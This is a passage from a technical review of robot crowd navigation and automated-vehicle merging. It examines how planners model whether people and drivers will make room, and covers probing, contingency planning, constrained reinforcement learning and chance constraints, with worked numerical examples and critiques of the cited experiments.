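In 2020 Trautman and Patel criticised interaction terms with adjustable settings such as α and *h*. A designer who tunes these to one crowd builds in an assumption about how far people will make room, which may be wrong for other crowds. Their replacement calculates the interaction from the forecasts alone. They treat the centre of a forecast as the person's intention and its spread as the person's flexibility, or willingness to depart from it. The factor for two forecasts is near 0 when they overlap heavily and near 1 when they stay well apart.

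This removes the tuning but relies heavily on the spread of each person's forecast. A forecast can be wide because the person is willing to move or because the robot has tracked them badly, and the calculation treats both cases the same way. The robot could therefore expect the most cooperation from somebody it can barely see.

Trautman and Patel also replaced random sampling with a step-by-step search for the most probable paths. Even with 100,000 samples, the sampling version produced long and unsafe routes. The new method replans in about 0.2 seconds on a laptop. They report that in 242 runs on recorded crowds from the ETH data, it was competitive with human pedestrians on safety and efficiency.

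### Policies that learn whom to watch

A policy can learn to rely on cooperation without an explicit model of it, by training with simulated people who leave different amounts of room in different situations. To handle crowds of varying size, many such policies use attention, a way for a neural network to weigh its inputs. The network scores each neighbour based on position and movement, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The network uses these weights to combine its information about the neighbours into one fixed-length summary, which the policy uses to choose a movement.

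SARL, an influential policy from 2019, gives every detected person at least some weight. Malmir and colleagues warn that people who don't matter to the decision can then make the robot hesitate. Their system, TASC, adapts a method that gives no weight to people with unusually low scores. In one simulated crossing, the person blocking the robot's route had a weight of about 0.63, while the others had between 0.03 and 0.16. But with up to ten pedestrians, the finished policy performed almost the same when everyone received some weight.

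Information about imminent collisions mattered more. TASC estimates each pedestrian's time to collision by dividing the gap by the speed at which it is closing. Malmir and colleagues trained four policies with this estimate and four without it, and those without it succeeded 4 to 7 percentage points less often.

The policy's low freezing rate does not show that it learned how people cooperate, because its reward penalised running out of time as heavily as a collision and gave a bonus for moving forward. Malmir and colleagues attribute the policy's tendency not to wait and its high collision rate to these incentives and to pedestrians who walked into the robot when it was stopped.

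### Staying out of the way and going with the flow

Other methods depend less on people yielding. *Frozone* identifies people who are about to cross in front of the robot. A person on the robot's right counts, for example, if they are walking left within 45 degrees of straight across. The method predicts where these people will be a moment later and treats the smallest convex shape around those positions as a zone where the robot could get stuck. It then turns the robot by the smallest angle that avoids the zone, passing behind people where possible. A learned policy handles ordinary collision avoidance.

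According to the paper, this reduces freezing by more than 80 per cent compared with earlier methods. However, the zone includes the space between people, so the robot may avoid a gap it could fit through. The robot also needs somewhere else to go, and it has nowhere when a row of people fills a corridor.

In *HiCrowd*, Zhu and colleagues have the robot move with the crowd. The system groups nearby people by position, direction and speed. A learned policy then chooses a point for the robot to head towards, and a short-range planner steers it there while keeping away from people. This planner assumes that everyone will keep their current velocity, so it does not rely on anyone yielding.

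The policy earns reward for reaching the goal, getting closer to it, and matching a nearby group. A robot half a metre from a group and moving exactly as the group does scores 0.78 for matching. If their directions differ by 30 degrees, the score drops to 0.014. The reward has no collision penalty because the short-range planner handles collision avoidance. A version trained without the matching reward learned more slowly but eventually performed well, which suggests that following people is useful in itself.

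Zhu and colleagues tested the system on recorded scenes from the ETH and UCY pedestrian data sets, averaging about seven people per scene. In one version of the test, simulated people started and finished where the recorded ones had, but reacted to the robot. In the other, they replayed their recorded paths regardless of what the robot did. The comparison included SARL, the more recent attention policy CrowdAttn, and the short-range planner alone.

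| Method | Collisions, people react | Collisions, people do not react | Out of time, people do not react |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARL | 0% | 71% | 5% |
| CrowdAttn | 0% | 44% | 1% |
| ORCA | 0% | 26% | 13% |
| HiCrowd | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Short-range planner alone | 0% | 9% | 15% |

All the methods had collisions when people stopped reacting to the robot, and none did when people reacted. The attention policies did worst. This is strong evidence for the objection to relying on people to yield, although real pedestrians would rarely ignore a robot so completely. In a separate simulation of two opposing crowds, CrowdAttn drove into the oncoming people and forced groups to split up. It caused no collisions in those tests, so this disruption did not show up in its collision rate.

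HiCrowd had slightly more collisions than the short-range planner alone but never ran out of time. When people did not react, it reached the goal in an average of 21.8 seconds with a freezing rate of 0.1 per cent, compared with 40.7 seconds and 5.6 per cent for the planner alone. It did even better in a denser artificial crowd, succeeding in 99 per cent of runs with people who did not react. That crowd consisted of groups walking in two opposite directions, which is ideal for a robot that looks for people to follow.

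The researchers also ran 20 trials in a busy science museum during a holiday, often with around ten people near the robot. They observed no collisions or freezing, even when the robot moved against or across the flow of people. Twenty trials without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. For safety, the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

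## How can an automated vehicle merge when drivers must make room for it?

A merging car moves faster than a robot in a crowd and has less time to correct a mistake about who will make room. In light traffic, it can look for a long enough gap. A car on the slip road that Bouton and colleagues simulated may find no such gap. With 14 cars evenly spaced on 150 metres of main road, the gaps would be 6.7 metres long, and a 4-metre car in the middle of one would have about 1.4 metres in front and the same behind.

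A driver opens a usable gap only in response to the merging car's movement. In the simulation, each driver compares their own time to the merge point with the merging car's, assuming both hold their speed. A driver with a cooperation level of *c*, between 0 and 1, yields if the car's time is less than *c* times their own. Suppose the driver is 15 metres from the merge point and the car is 10 metres from it, both travelling at 5 metres per second. Their times are 3 and 2 seconds, so the driver yields if *c* is above two-thirds, which is true of a third of the simulated drivers. If the car slows to 2.5 metres per second, its time rises to 4 seconds and nobody yields. If the car stops to wait for a gap, it would never arrive at that speed, so no driver makes room for it.

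### A driver who responds to the car's plan

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, modelled the other driver as someone who chooses the best reply to whatever the car is about to do. Let *r* be the car's movements over the next few seconds and *h* the driver's. The driver's reward is *D*(*r*, *h*) and the car's is *V*(*r*, *h*). The predicted reply is

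ĥ(*r*) = the *h* that maximises *D*(*r*, *h*),

and the planner then chooses the *r* that maximises *V*(*r*, ĥ(*r*)). The researchers estimated *D* by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward that makes observed human driving most probable.

Suppose a driver loses 1 point for slowing down and 10 for a near-collision. The driver does best to maintain speed if the automated car stays in its lane, but to slow down if the car moves across. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle predicts the same speed in both cases, so it predicts a collision if the car moves across. On a poster about their work, Sadigh and colleagues show that the car merged behind the driver when its planner treated the driver as an obstacle, and ahead when it predicted the driver's response.

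In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, Dragan (2017) reports that people in a driving simulator responded in ways that gave the car a significantly higher reward than it got with the obstacle model. The reward measures how well the car did, and the people who braked for it may have judged the outcome differently. Dragan keeps the model of how drivers respond simple because a full game, in which each side anticipates the other, takes too long to solve, can have many solutions, and describes everyday human decisions poorly.

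The simplification gives the car the first move. If the planner assumes that drivers will always act to avoid a crash, the car can cut in front of anyone. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that planners based on game theory were starting to make cars more aggressive, and proposed a way to include courtesy in the car's planning. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) still gave the car the first move but let the driver's response vary randomly around the best one, because real drivers will depart from any model.

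### Keeping a belief about each driver

Drivers differ, and a car can learn something about each one by watching. Bouton and colleagues' system keeps a belief *b*, the probability that a particular driver will yield, and updates it after every observation:

*b*′ = *bP*₁ / (*bP*₁ + (1 − *b*)*P*₀).

*P*₁ is the probability of the movement just observed if the driver is yielding, and *P*₀ is the probability if the driver is ignoring the car. To calculate them, the system simulates the last half-second under both assumptions and compares the results with what happened. It allows for errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre in position and 1 metre per second in speed. Without this allowance, a single observation would push the belief to 0 or 1.

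Suppose a yielding driver would brake at 2 metres per second squared and an unyielding one would hold their speed. If the driver brakes at exactly that rate, a 50 per cent belief that they are yielding rises to 63 per cent after one half-second step and to 89 per cent after four. Dragan describes a more general version, in which the belief is about the weights in the driver's reward function instead of whether the driver will yield.

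In 2019 Bouton and colleagues tested several policies and planners in 1,000 simulated dense merges, each with a limit of 50 seconds. A learned policy that received the beliefs as an input crashed in about 0.6 per cent of merges, compared with 2 per cent for a learned policy without them. One planner simulated many possible futures before each decision, using a fixed assumption about drivers. It was fastest when it assumed that everyone yields, and it was slowest and ran out of time most often when it assumed that nobody does. It crashed in far more than 1 per cent of merges under both assumptions, so assuming that nobody yields did not make the car safe.

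The same planner had no crashes when it was given each driver's true cooperation level, although it still ran out of time in many merges. Bouton and colleagues think more computing time would have helped. The learned policies timed out much less often and were nearly as fast as the planner that assumed everyone yields. But the simulated drivers followed the same rule in training and testing, and a crash rate of 0.6 per cent means about one crash in 170 merges. The researchers say a real vehicle would need a further safety mechanism.

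### Edging forward to find out

An automated vehicle learns little from watching a driver if yielding and unyielding drivers would behave the same way. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) gives an example in which a car drives ahead of a driver who would like to go faster. Because the car never does anything to trigger a reaction, it infers that the driver wants to go only as fast as it does.

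A merging car can trigger a reaction by edging forward. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent belief that the next driver will yield. When the car edges forward, 80 per cent of yielding drivers visibly slow down. So do 10 per cent of the others, perhaps because of traffic ahead. If the driver slows, the belief rises to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89.

If the driver does not slow, it falls to 0.18.

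Suppose also that merging in front of a driver who yields scores 10, and merging in front of one who doesn't scores −40 on average, counting both crashes and near misses. Staying back scores 0. Merging is then worthwhile only if the belief that the driver will yield is above 80 per cent.

| What the car has observed | Belief that the driver yields | Average score for merging | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
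| Nothing yet | 50% | −15 | Do not merge yet |
| The driver slowed | 89% | +4.4 | Merge |
| The driver did not slow | 18% | −31 | Stay back |

The car has no reason to merge unless it first edges forward. The driver slows in 45 per cent of cases, so edging forward is worth 2 points on average, before subtracting for the time and risk it adds.

A planner that assumes a fixed reaction cannot use this information. If it assumes drivers always yield, it merges at once and loses 15 points on average. If it assumes they never yield, it ignores the driver's braking and waits until a full gap happens to appear. Even a planner that correctly assumes half of drivers yield will never merge in front of a driver if it keeps its estimate at 50 per cent whatever that driver does.

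A heavy crash penalty means the car needs more evidence before it merges. If merging in front of an unyielding driver scores −1,000, the car must be more than 99 per cent sure that the driver will yield. Seeing the driver slow down once raises its belief to 89 per cent, a second time to 98.5 and a third to 99.8, provided each slowdown is independent evidence. The slowdowns may not be independent, since a driver who is braking for a queue ahead will slow every time.

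Sadigh and colleagues' poster also shows how to reward a car directly for learning about a driver. At each step the car receives

*H*(*b*) − *H*(*b*′) + λ × (its ordinary reward),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50 per cent belief and 0 for certainty. In the example, edging forward lowers the entropy to 0.60 bits on average, a gain of 0.40. If λ is too small, the car may keep testing drivers to gain information it does not need. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, report that active probing significantly outperformed passive estimation. It also led a car to inch forward at an intersection to see whether it could go, although nobody had programmed that movement as a signal.

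### A separate forecast for each candidate plan

Recent planners replace the hand-written driver model with a network trained on recorded traffic. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, use a network that forecasts the surrounding vehicles one step at a time. Let *x* be the car's candidate plan and *y*ₖ the positions of the other vehicles at step *k*. The probability of a complete forecast is the product, over all steps, of

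*p*(*y*ₖ | *x*₀, …, *x*ₖ₋₁, *y*₀, …, *y*ₖ₋₁).

In the forecast, the other drivers therefore respond only to what the car has done so far, whereas the driver in Sadigh and colleagues' model responds to the car's whole plan at once.

The planner makes random changes to its current plan to produce many candidates and groups similar ones together. It then samples several possible reactions to a representative of each group. A candidate's score is its average over those reactions, plus an extra penalty if the estimated collision probability exceeds a threshold. The new plan is an average of all the candidates, with much more weight on those with low scores.

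This formula does not explicitly reward gaining information, but it can still favour probing. If edging forward would make a driver's intentions clear, the sampled reactions to that plan vary less, which can lower the estimated risk.

Mustafa and colleagues compared their method with four others in the nuPlan driving simulator, using simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All five methods used the same forecasting network and search, so the comparison is unusually well controlled. The table shows results for merging into an adjacent lane and from an on-ramp.

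| Forecast used by the planner | Merged, adjacent lane | Time, adjacent lane | Crashed, on-ramp | Time, on-ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75% | 11.8 s | 0% | 8.3 s |
| Ignores the car's plan | 37.5% | 13.0 s | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Uses only the previous plan | 56.25% | 12.5 s | 25% | 7.8 s |
| One most likely reaction per driver | 62.5% | 12.5 s | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Probabilities stay fixed over the forecast | 56.25% | 12.3 s | 15% | 9.1 s |

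The planner that ignored its own influence on other drivers merged least often and took longest. The three that allowed for drivers' reactions in a limited way were quicker, but they crashed in 15 to 25 per cent of on-ramp runs because they overestimated how readily drivers would yield. In a third test, a left turn across oncoming traffic, the full method had no crashes and deadlocked in 5 per cent of runs. The others crashed in 5 to 10 per cent and deadlocked in 10 to 30 per cent.

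These percentages come from only 20 runs per scenario. If two planners were equally safe, a result as lopsided as 0 crashes against 5 would still occur about once in 20 comparisons. The adjacent-lane merge rates are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which 20 runs cannot produce, so some runs seem to be missing. If there were 16 runs, the full method completed two more merges than its closest rival and three more than the version with fixed probabilities, which cannot probe. The results support forecasting several possible reactions to each plan, but they are weak evidence for probing.

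Other recent results vary widely. In simulated traffic, the planner in *MPCFormer* (2025) reached a motorway exit in over 90 per cent of attempts and crashed in 0.5 per cent on average, while the two planners it was compared with averaged 71 and 39.3 per cent success. In one set of cases, the weaker of the two missed the exit in 44 per cent of attempts and crashed in 17 per cent. *CARGO* (2026), which trains several automated vehicles to drive cooperatively, achieved a merge rate of only 31 per cent in its densest traffic, compared with 18.67 per cent for the best alternative. Many attempts ended with neither a crash nor a merge.

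An automated vehicle can leave large safety margins in most merges and still crash in others. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, on entering a roundabout with circulating traffic. Autoware crashed in 8 of 120 runs. In 99 of the other 112, the two vehicles passed through the same spot so far apart in time that the paper rated the gap ultra-conservative. All 8 crashes happened in runs where the other vehicle started unusually close, 1.2 to 1.4 seconds from a collision.

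### Keeping a way out until the driver reacts

Edging forward is safe only if the car can still back out. Contingency planning builds this into the plan by starting with a single path and then splitting it into branches, one for each possible reaction. *RACP* (2024) minimises

*J*(shared part) + *p*₁*J*₁ + *p*₂*J*₂ + …,

where *J* is a cost, *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the costs of the separate branches, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the reactions they are meant for. The shared part lasts until the branching time, when the car expects to know what the driver is doing. In a merge, one branch might enter ahead of the driver and the other stop or enter behind. The shared part has to leave both possible.

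The branching time depends on the car's speed. Suppose the car is 4 metres short of the main lane and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. At 3 metres per second it needs 1.1 metres to stop, so it has to decide within about one second. At 1 metre per second it needs only 12.5 centimetres and can wait almost four seconds. In the earlier example, the belief took two seconds of braking to reach 89 per cent, so the faster car would have to decide before then. But a slower car is less likely to make drivers yield, because they expect to reach the merge point first.

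*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) calculates the latest possible branching time from the set of positions the car can still reach. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires every plan to end in one of two safe regions, behind the other vehicle or ahead of it, so that the planner never runs out of acceptable plans.

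An earlier version gives the escape route priority however unlikely the hazard is. Alsterda and Gerdes (2021), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Linear Time-Varying Systems*, plan two paths at once, one for performance and one to avoid a possible hazard. Both paths start with the same command, so the car can still follow the safe path after carrying it out. They tested this on a full-size vehicle, using an obstacle that appeared suddenly.

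Keeping a safe branch is less restrictive than assuming the worst. *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023) simulated a car approaching a traffic light of unknown colour. The branching planner was as safe as one that assumed red until it could see otherwise, and its average cost was never higher. A planner that assumed green did about as well as the branching planner only when red was unlikely. Because a traffic light does not react to the car, this test shows the value of postponing a decision but not of influencing a driver.

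*RACP* cautions that the branch probabilities are usually poor and that relying on them entirely could cause collisions, so it adds a separate measure of risk. The branches also protect the car only against reactions in the forecast. If a driver speeds up to close the gap and no branch allows for that, the planned escape may not be available.

### Simulated drivers who yield too much or too little

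A policy trained in simulation learns how its simulated drivers behave. In the probing example, suppose 90 per cent of simulated drivers yield. Merging at once then scores 5 points on average, so training does little to reward watching for a reaction. On a road where only half of drivers yield, the same policy loses an average of 15 points per merge. If only 10 per cent of simulated drivers yield, merging at once loses 35 points on average, and the policy may learn never to try. A designer could then blame the crash penalty for being too high when the cause is an unrealistic simulator.

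Bouton and colleagues reduced this risk by giving their simulated drivers the full range of cooperation levels. This helps only if real drivers fall within that range, and the researchers concede that their model may not represent human driving precisely. In merging trials with human drivers, reported in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), the vehicle already on the highway usually stayed in front and let the other merge behind it. A simulator in which most drivers fall back to let a car in ahead of them would therefore overstate how often drivers yield, at least in situations like these.

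Training a forecasting network on real traffic removes the hand-written rule but introduces a different bias. People tend to merge when another driver has already begun to make room, so merging and yielding occur together in the recordings. A network can learn this association and predict that merging will cause a driver to yield. This could be one reason several of the planners that Mustafa and colleagues tested overestimated how much other drivers would cooperate. Recordings of drivers who refused to yield would help, as would trials in which the car varies its behaviour.

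### Whether drivers exploit a cautious vehicle

If drivers learn that an automated vehicle always backs down, they may stop making room for it. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* describes a 2021 study that found people are keen to exploit machines they expect to cooperate. The study's senior author, the philosopher Ophelia Deroy, warned that automated cars could cause traffic jams if nobody lets them in.

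The best evidence from real roads comes from *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), which used Waymo's recordings to compare 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo's automated vehicles with 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo vehicles and 9.57 metres in front of the others. Among vehicles travelling at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

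The difference in the data is real, but drivers may have learned that Waymo's vehicles brake reliably, which would make a shorter gap a reasonable choice rather than exploitation. The vehicles also leave more space in front, and that could affect which manoeuvres are possible. Gaps under 5 metres, the most dangerous kind, were less common in front of the Waymo vehicles, at 9.1 per cent compared with 14.4.

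The drivers who cut in were typically about 7 kilometres an hour faster than the Waymo vehicle. Alhuraish and colleagues take this as a sign that the drivers expected to be accommodated, but it means they were pulling away from the Waymo vehicle. The gap was closing in only 61 of the 706 cases, which makes the manoeuvres less threatening than their length suggests.

Experiments also give mixed results on whether drivers exploit automated vehicles. *In the driver's mind* (2024) cites two studies in which drivers who had been told how automated vehicles would behave accepted shorter gaps in front of them at intersections. Three studies that gave no such information found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own experiment on overtaking with an oncoming vehicle. In an earlier British trial, reported in Road Safety GB's *Majority of human drivers don't 'bully' autonomous vehicles*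 (2017), most drivers did not change their behaviour either. Exploitation may therefore depend on what drivers know about automated vehicles, in which case it could grow as the vehicles become familiar.

Keeping a belief about each driver would not solve this problem. Suppose the share of drivers who yield in the probing example falls from 50 to 20 per cent. One slowdown would then raise the car's belief that a driver will yield to only 67 per cent, below the 80 per cent needed to merge. A second slowdown would raise it to 94 per cent, but only about one driver in seven would slow twice, so the car would have to try about seven drivers on average before it could merge, instead of about two.

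A vehicle could discourage drivers from exploiting it by being less predictable about when it gives way, and Alhuraish and colleagues ask whether regulators should allow limited variation of this kind. It could also reciprocate how other drivers treat it. The algorithm in *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) is meant to do this, and is based on data from human drivers at intersections where it was unclear who should yield. Either approach would need a safe fallback, because a driver who expects the car to give way may not be ready to brake when it doesn't.

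## How can a planner be given a limit on risk instead of a penalty?

A designer can set a crash penalty and accept the crash rate that results, or set an acceptable level of risk and let the training or the planner determine how much caution it requires. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the difference, using a cost that measures harm separately from the reward. One policy has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and another has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning would select the first policy for its higher return, but a limit of 8 on the cost rules it out and leaves the second.

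A penalty leads to the same choice only if its size is right. If each unit of cost deducts λ points, the policies score 90 − 12λ and 70 − 5λ, so the second scores higher once λ is above about 2.9. A policy that never moves, with a return and a cost of 0, scores higher than both once λ is above 14. A designer who guesses a λ of 2 therefore gets the risky policy, while a guess of 20 produces a vehicle that never moves.

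### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Let *J*(π) be the expected return of a policy π, *J*_C(π) its expected cost and *d* the limit. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, state the problem as

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *d*.

If the cost of an episode is 1 when it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, *J*_C is the probability of a crash and *d* is the upper limit on that probability.

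The usual method alternates between two steps. One changes the policy to increase *J*(π) − λ(*J*_C(π) − *d*), where λ is called the Lagrange multiplier. Since λ*d* is the same for every policy, this step is ordinary training with a crash penalty of λ. The other step compares the measured cost, *Ĵ*_C, with the limit and adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*Ĵ*_C − *d*)).

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. The penalty rises while the policy exceeds the cap and falls while it stays below.

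A fixed penalty is therefore a guess at the value where λ would settle. In the earlier example, a car waits for a gap with risks anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent, loses 0.1 points per gap and gains 30 for success. To keep crashes to 0.1 per cent of episodes, the car should take only gaps with a risk below 0.2 per cent, which requires a penalty of about 4,970. If traffic worsens and the risks run up to 20 per cent, the same penalty gives a crash rate of 0.14 per cent, and meeting the 0.1 per cent limit would require a penalty of about 9,970. If the risks run only up to 5 per cent, a penalty of about 2,470 is enough, and keeping the old one makes the car wait for 35 gaps on average instead of 25.

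*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. Among those that did not clearly reduce the return, it kept the one with the fewest violations. This rule selected 0.3 in one simulated environment and 1 in another.

A parked car satisfies any cap on risk, so a cap does not force a vehicle to drive. In the gap example, the best way to meet a cap of 0.01 per cent is to attempt the manoeuvre in only 30 per cent of episodes, with a risk of 0.033 per cent each time, and to stay parked in the rest.

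A cap on average risk can also allow high risk in particular places. For example, a car that visits ten junctions equally often meets a 1 per cent cap even if it crashes on 10 per cent of its visits to one of them and never crashes at the others. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method that addresses this by giving each state its own multiplier.

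### How the multiplier fails in training

Suppose the cap is 1 per cent, η is 1,000, and the crash rate over five batches of training is 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 per cent. The multiplier rises by 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, so it peaks at 100 just as the policy meets the cap. That penalty may be far higher than is now needed to keep the crash rate at the cap. The policy keeps getting more cautious, the multiplier falls until crashes return, and the cycle repeats. Stooke and colleagues saw cost and multiplier rise and fall this way throughout training.

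With a tight cap, λ can rise much faster than it can fall, because the measured crash rate cannot go below zero and so one update can lower λ by at most η*d*. With a cap of 0.1 per cent, a single batch with a 20 per cent crash rate raises λ by as much as 199 crash-free batches can lower it. An untrained policy crashes often, so λ can grow large enough to cause the same learning trap as a heavy fixed penalty. λ falls again while the vehicle is parked, but perhaps too late for the policy to resume practising.

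*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) warns that this build-up can happen when the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe. To address this, it replaces the running total of violations with a weighted average, so that older violations count for less.

If the limit is zero, λ can never fall. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for zero collisions and caps λ to limit its influence. If some collisions are unavoidable, λ rises to the cap and stays there, so the designer is again choosing a fixed penalty.

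Rare crashes also make the measured crash rate unreliable. Suppose a policy crashes in exactly 0.1 per cent of episodes, matching its cap, and each batch has 100 episodes. About 90 per cent of batches contain no crash, and each lowers λ slightly. A batch with one crash raises λ by nine times as much. The changes cancel on average, but λ and the policy both keep changing.

Stooke and colleagues reduced the swings with a method from control engineering. The ordinary update adjusts the penalty based only on accumulated violations. They added one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing, so the penalty can rise early and drop as soon as the policy complies. Policies trained with this "PID" method kept to their limits far better in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks.

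Recent papers still report this problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, for a fixed policy, the best multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost crosses the limit, even if the cost is known exactly. It adds terms that make this change gradual. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls instability a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier, and tries to stabilise a network that sets a multiplier for every state. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), a standard multiplier method had a violation rate of about 90 per cent in one task with a simulated car and 47 per cent in another.

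### A test of strict and relaxed limits in driving

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested cost limits in the CARLA driving simulator. Their method, PPO-LTL, checks whether the car follows traffic rules written in formal logic and adds a cost for each violation. They trained each policy three times.

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
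|---|---|---|
| No constraint (PPO) | 0.262 | 1.3% |
| Ordinary multiplier method | 0.233 | 7.7% |
| TIRL-PPO | 0.173 | 8.3% |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit of 0.02 | 0.143 | 7.7% |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed limit of 0.1 | 0.170 | 23.6% |

TIRL-PPO, an alternative safe-learning method, had a low collision rate partly because the car hardly moved, which the paper describes as the freezing robot problem. Relaxing the limit on PPO-LTL tripled the distance the car travelled along the route and raised the collision rate only slightly. The strict limit therefore seems to have made the planner over-conservative, but the collision rates of the two versions varied by 0.110 and 0.148 between training runs, so the small difference between the rates means little.

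The strict version also seems to have missed its target, with an average cost of 0.25, more than ten times the limit. The relaxed version averaged 0.08, which was within its limit. In further tests with limits of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.5, the collision rate rose from 0.229 to 0.395 as the limit loosened, but the car never completed more than 4.5 per cent of the route. The experiment shows how to report safety and progress together, but it cannot show which limit is best, because all the policies had only 100,000 steps of training and drove badly.

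### Chance constraints and risk budgets

A planner that forecasts people's movements can apply a limit on risk directly to each plan, without any training. This limit, called a chance constraint, requires the probability of a collision to stay below a stated level. If the forecast error follows a normal distribution, the constraint becomes a safety margin around each person's expected position. To keep the probability of hitting one person at one moment below 1 per cent, the robot must stay at least 2.33 standard deviations of the forecast error from that position, plus an allowance for the width of both bodies.

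A plan covers many time steps and usually several people. With 20 time steps and 5 people, there are 100 possible collisions, each with its own constraint. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one event is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. The planner can therefore treat 1 per cent as a risk budget and divide it among the 100 constraints. An equal split leaves 0.01 per cent each, which increases the margin from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations.

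Most of the constraints don't need their full share, because most people are far from the robot most of the time. If only 5 of the 100 matter, each can have 0.2 per cent, and the margin falls to 2.88 standard deviations. The other 95 still need some of the risk, since a normal distribution never quite reaches zero. If they split 0.05 per cent, each needs a margin of about 4.4 standard deviations, which is easy to keep from somebody across the room, and the margin for the 5 that matter rises only to 2.89.

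How the allowed risk is split among the constraints can decide whether a robot freezes. For example, a robot half a metre wide passing a person of the same width in the middle of a 4-metre corridor can leave a gap of at most 1.25 metres. If the total risk limit is 1 per cent and the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.4 metres, an equal split requires a gap of 1.49 metres, so the planner rejects the path. Concentrating the same total risk on the five constraints that matter reduces the required gap to 1.15 metres, and the robot can pass.

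### Dividing the budget

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares this to dividing a scarce resource and credits the idea of risk allocation to Ono and Williams, who developed it in 2008. The planner cannot know in advance which constraints will matter, because that depends on the path, and the path depends on the split. Their method, iterative risk allocation, alternates between the two. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) sets out the steps:

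1. Fix the shares and find the best path.
2. Check which constraints are active, meaning that the path runs right up against their margins.
3. Reduce the shares of the inactive constraints and give the freed risk to the active ones.
4. Repeat until the cost of the path stops improving.

In the example, suppose that each of the 95 inactive constraints is allotted a risk of 0.01 per cent but uses only 0.0001 per cent, and that each round takes away half of the unused risk. The margin for the five active constraints falls from 3.72 standard deviations to 3.08 after one round, 2.97 after two and 2.92 after three. The planner has to solve the path problem again in each round, and a robot that replans ten times a second may not have time for that.

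### Why adding up the risks overstates the total

Boole's inequality counts an outcome twice if it violates two constraints. This hardly matters when the events are independent. A hundred independent collision risks of 0.01 per cent add up to 1 per cent, and the true probability of at least one collision is 0.995 per cent. But a person who is in the robot's way now will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. If each person's forecast error stays the same for all 20 time steps, a collision at one step implies a collision at every step. The true probability for five people is then about 0.05 per cent, a twentieth of the 1 per cent budget, so the robot is far more cautious than its designer intended.

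*Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), a paper on power grids, notes that even the best division of the risk budget remains conservative because it ignores the chance of violations happening together. Its method estimates that chance instead.

Even so, adding up risks usually works better than the simpler method of drawing a region around each forecast and forbidding all of it. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (2019) says the region method is more conservative in general. An ellipse that contains 99 per cent of a person's possible positions extends 3.03 standard deviations in every direction, but a robot passing on one side needs only 2.33 to keep the risk of collision to 1 per cent.

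### Counting how bad the worst cases are

A chance constraint treats a brushed elbow and a collision at full speed alike. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) accounts for severity by averaging the outcomes in the worst fraction of cases, usually written α. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks, the average is limited to the worst outcomes.

*DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR as a limit on a measure of safety that is negative when the robot is in danger. If the average of the worst 1 per cent of cases is still safe, the probability of danger must be below 1 per cent. For a normal distribution, this requires a margin of 2.67 standard deviations, compared with 2.33 for a direct 1 per cent limit on the probability of danger, and reduces that probability to about 0.4 per cent.

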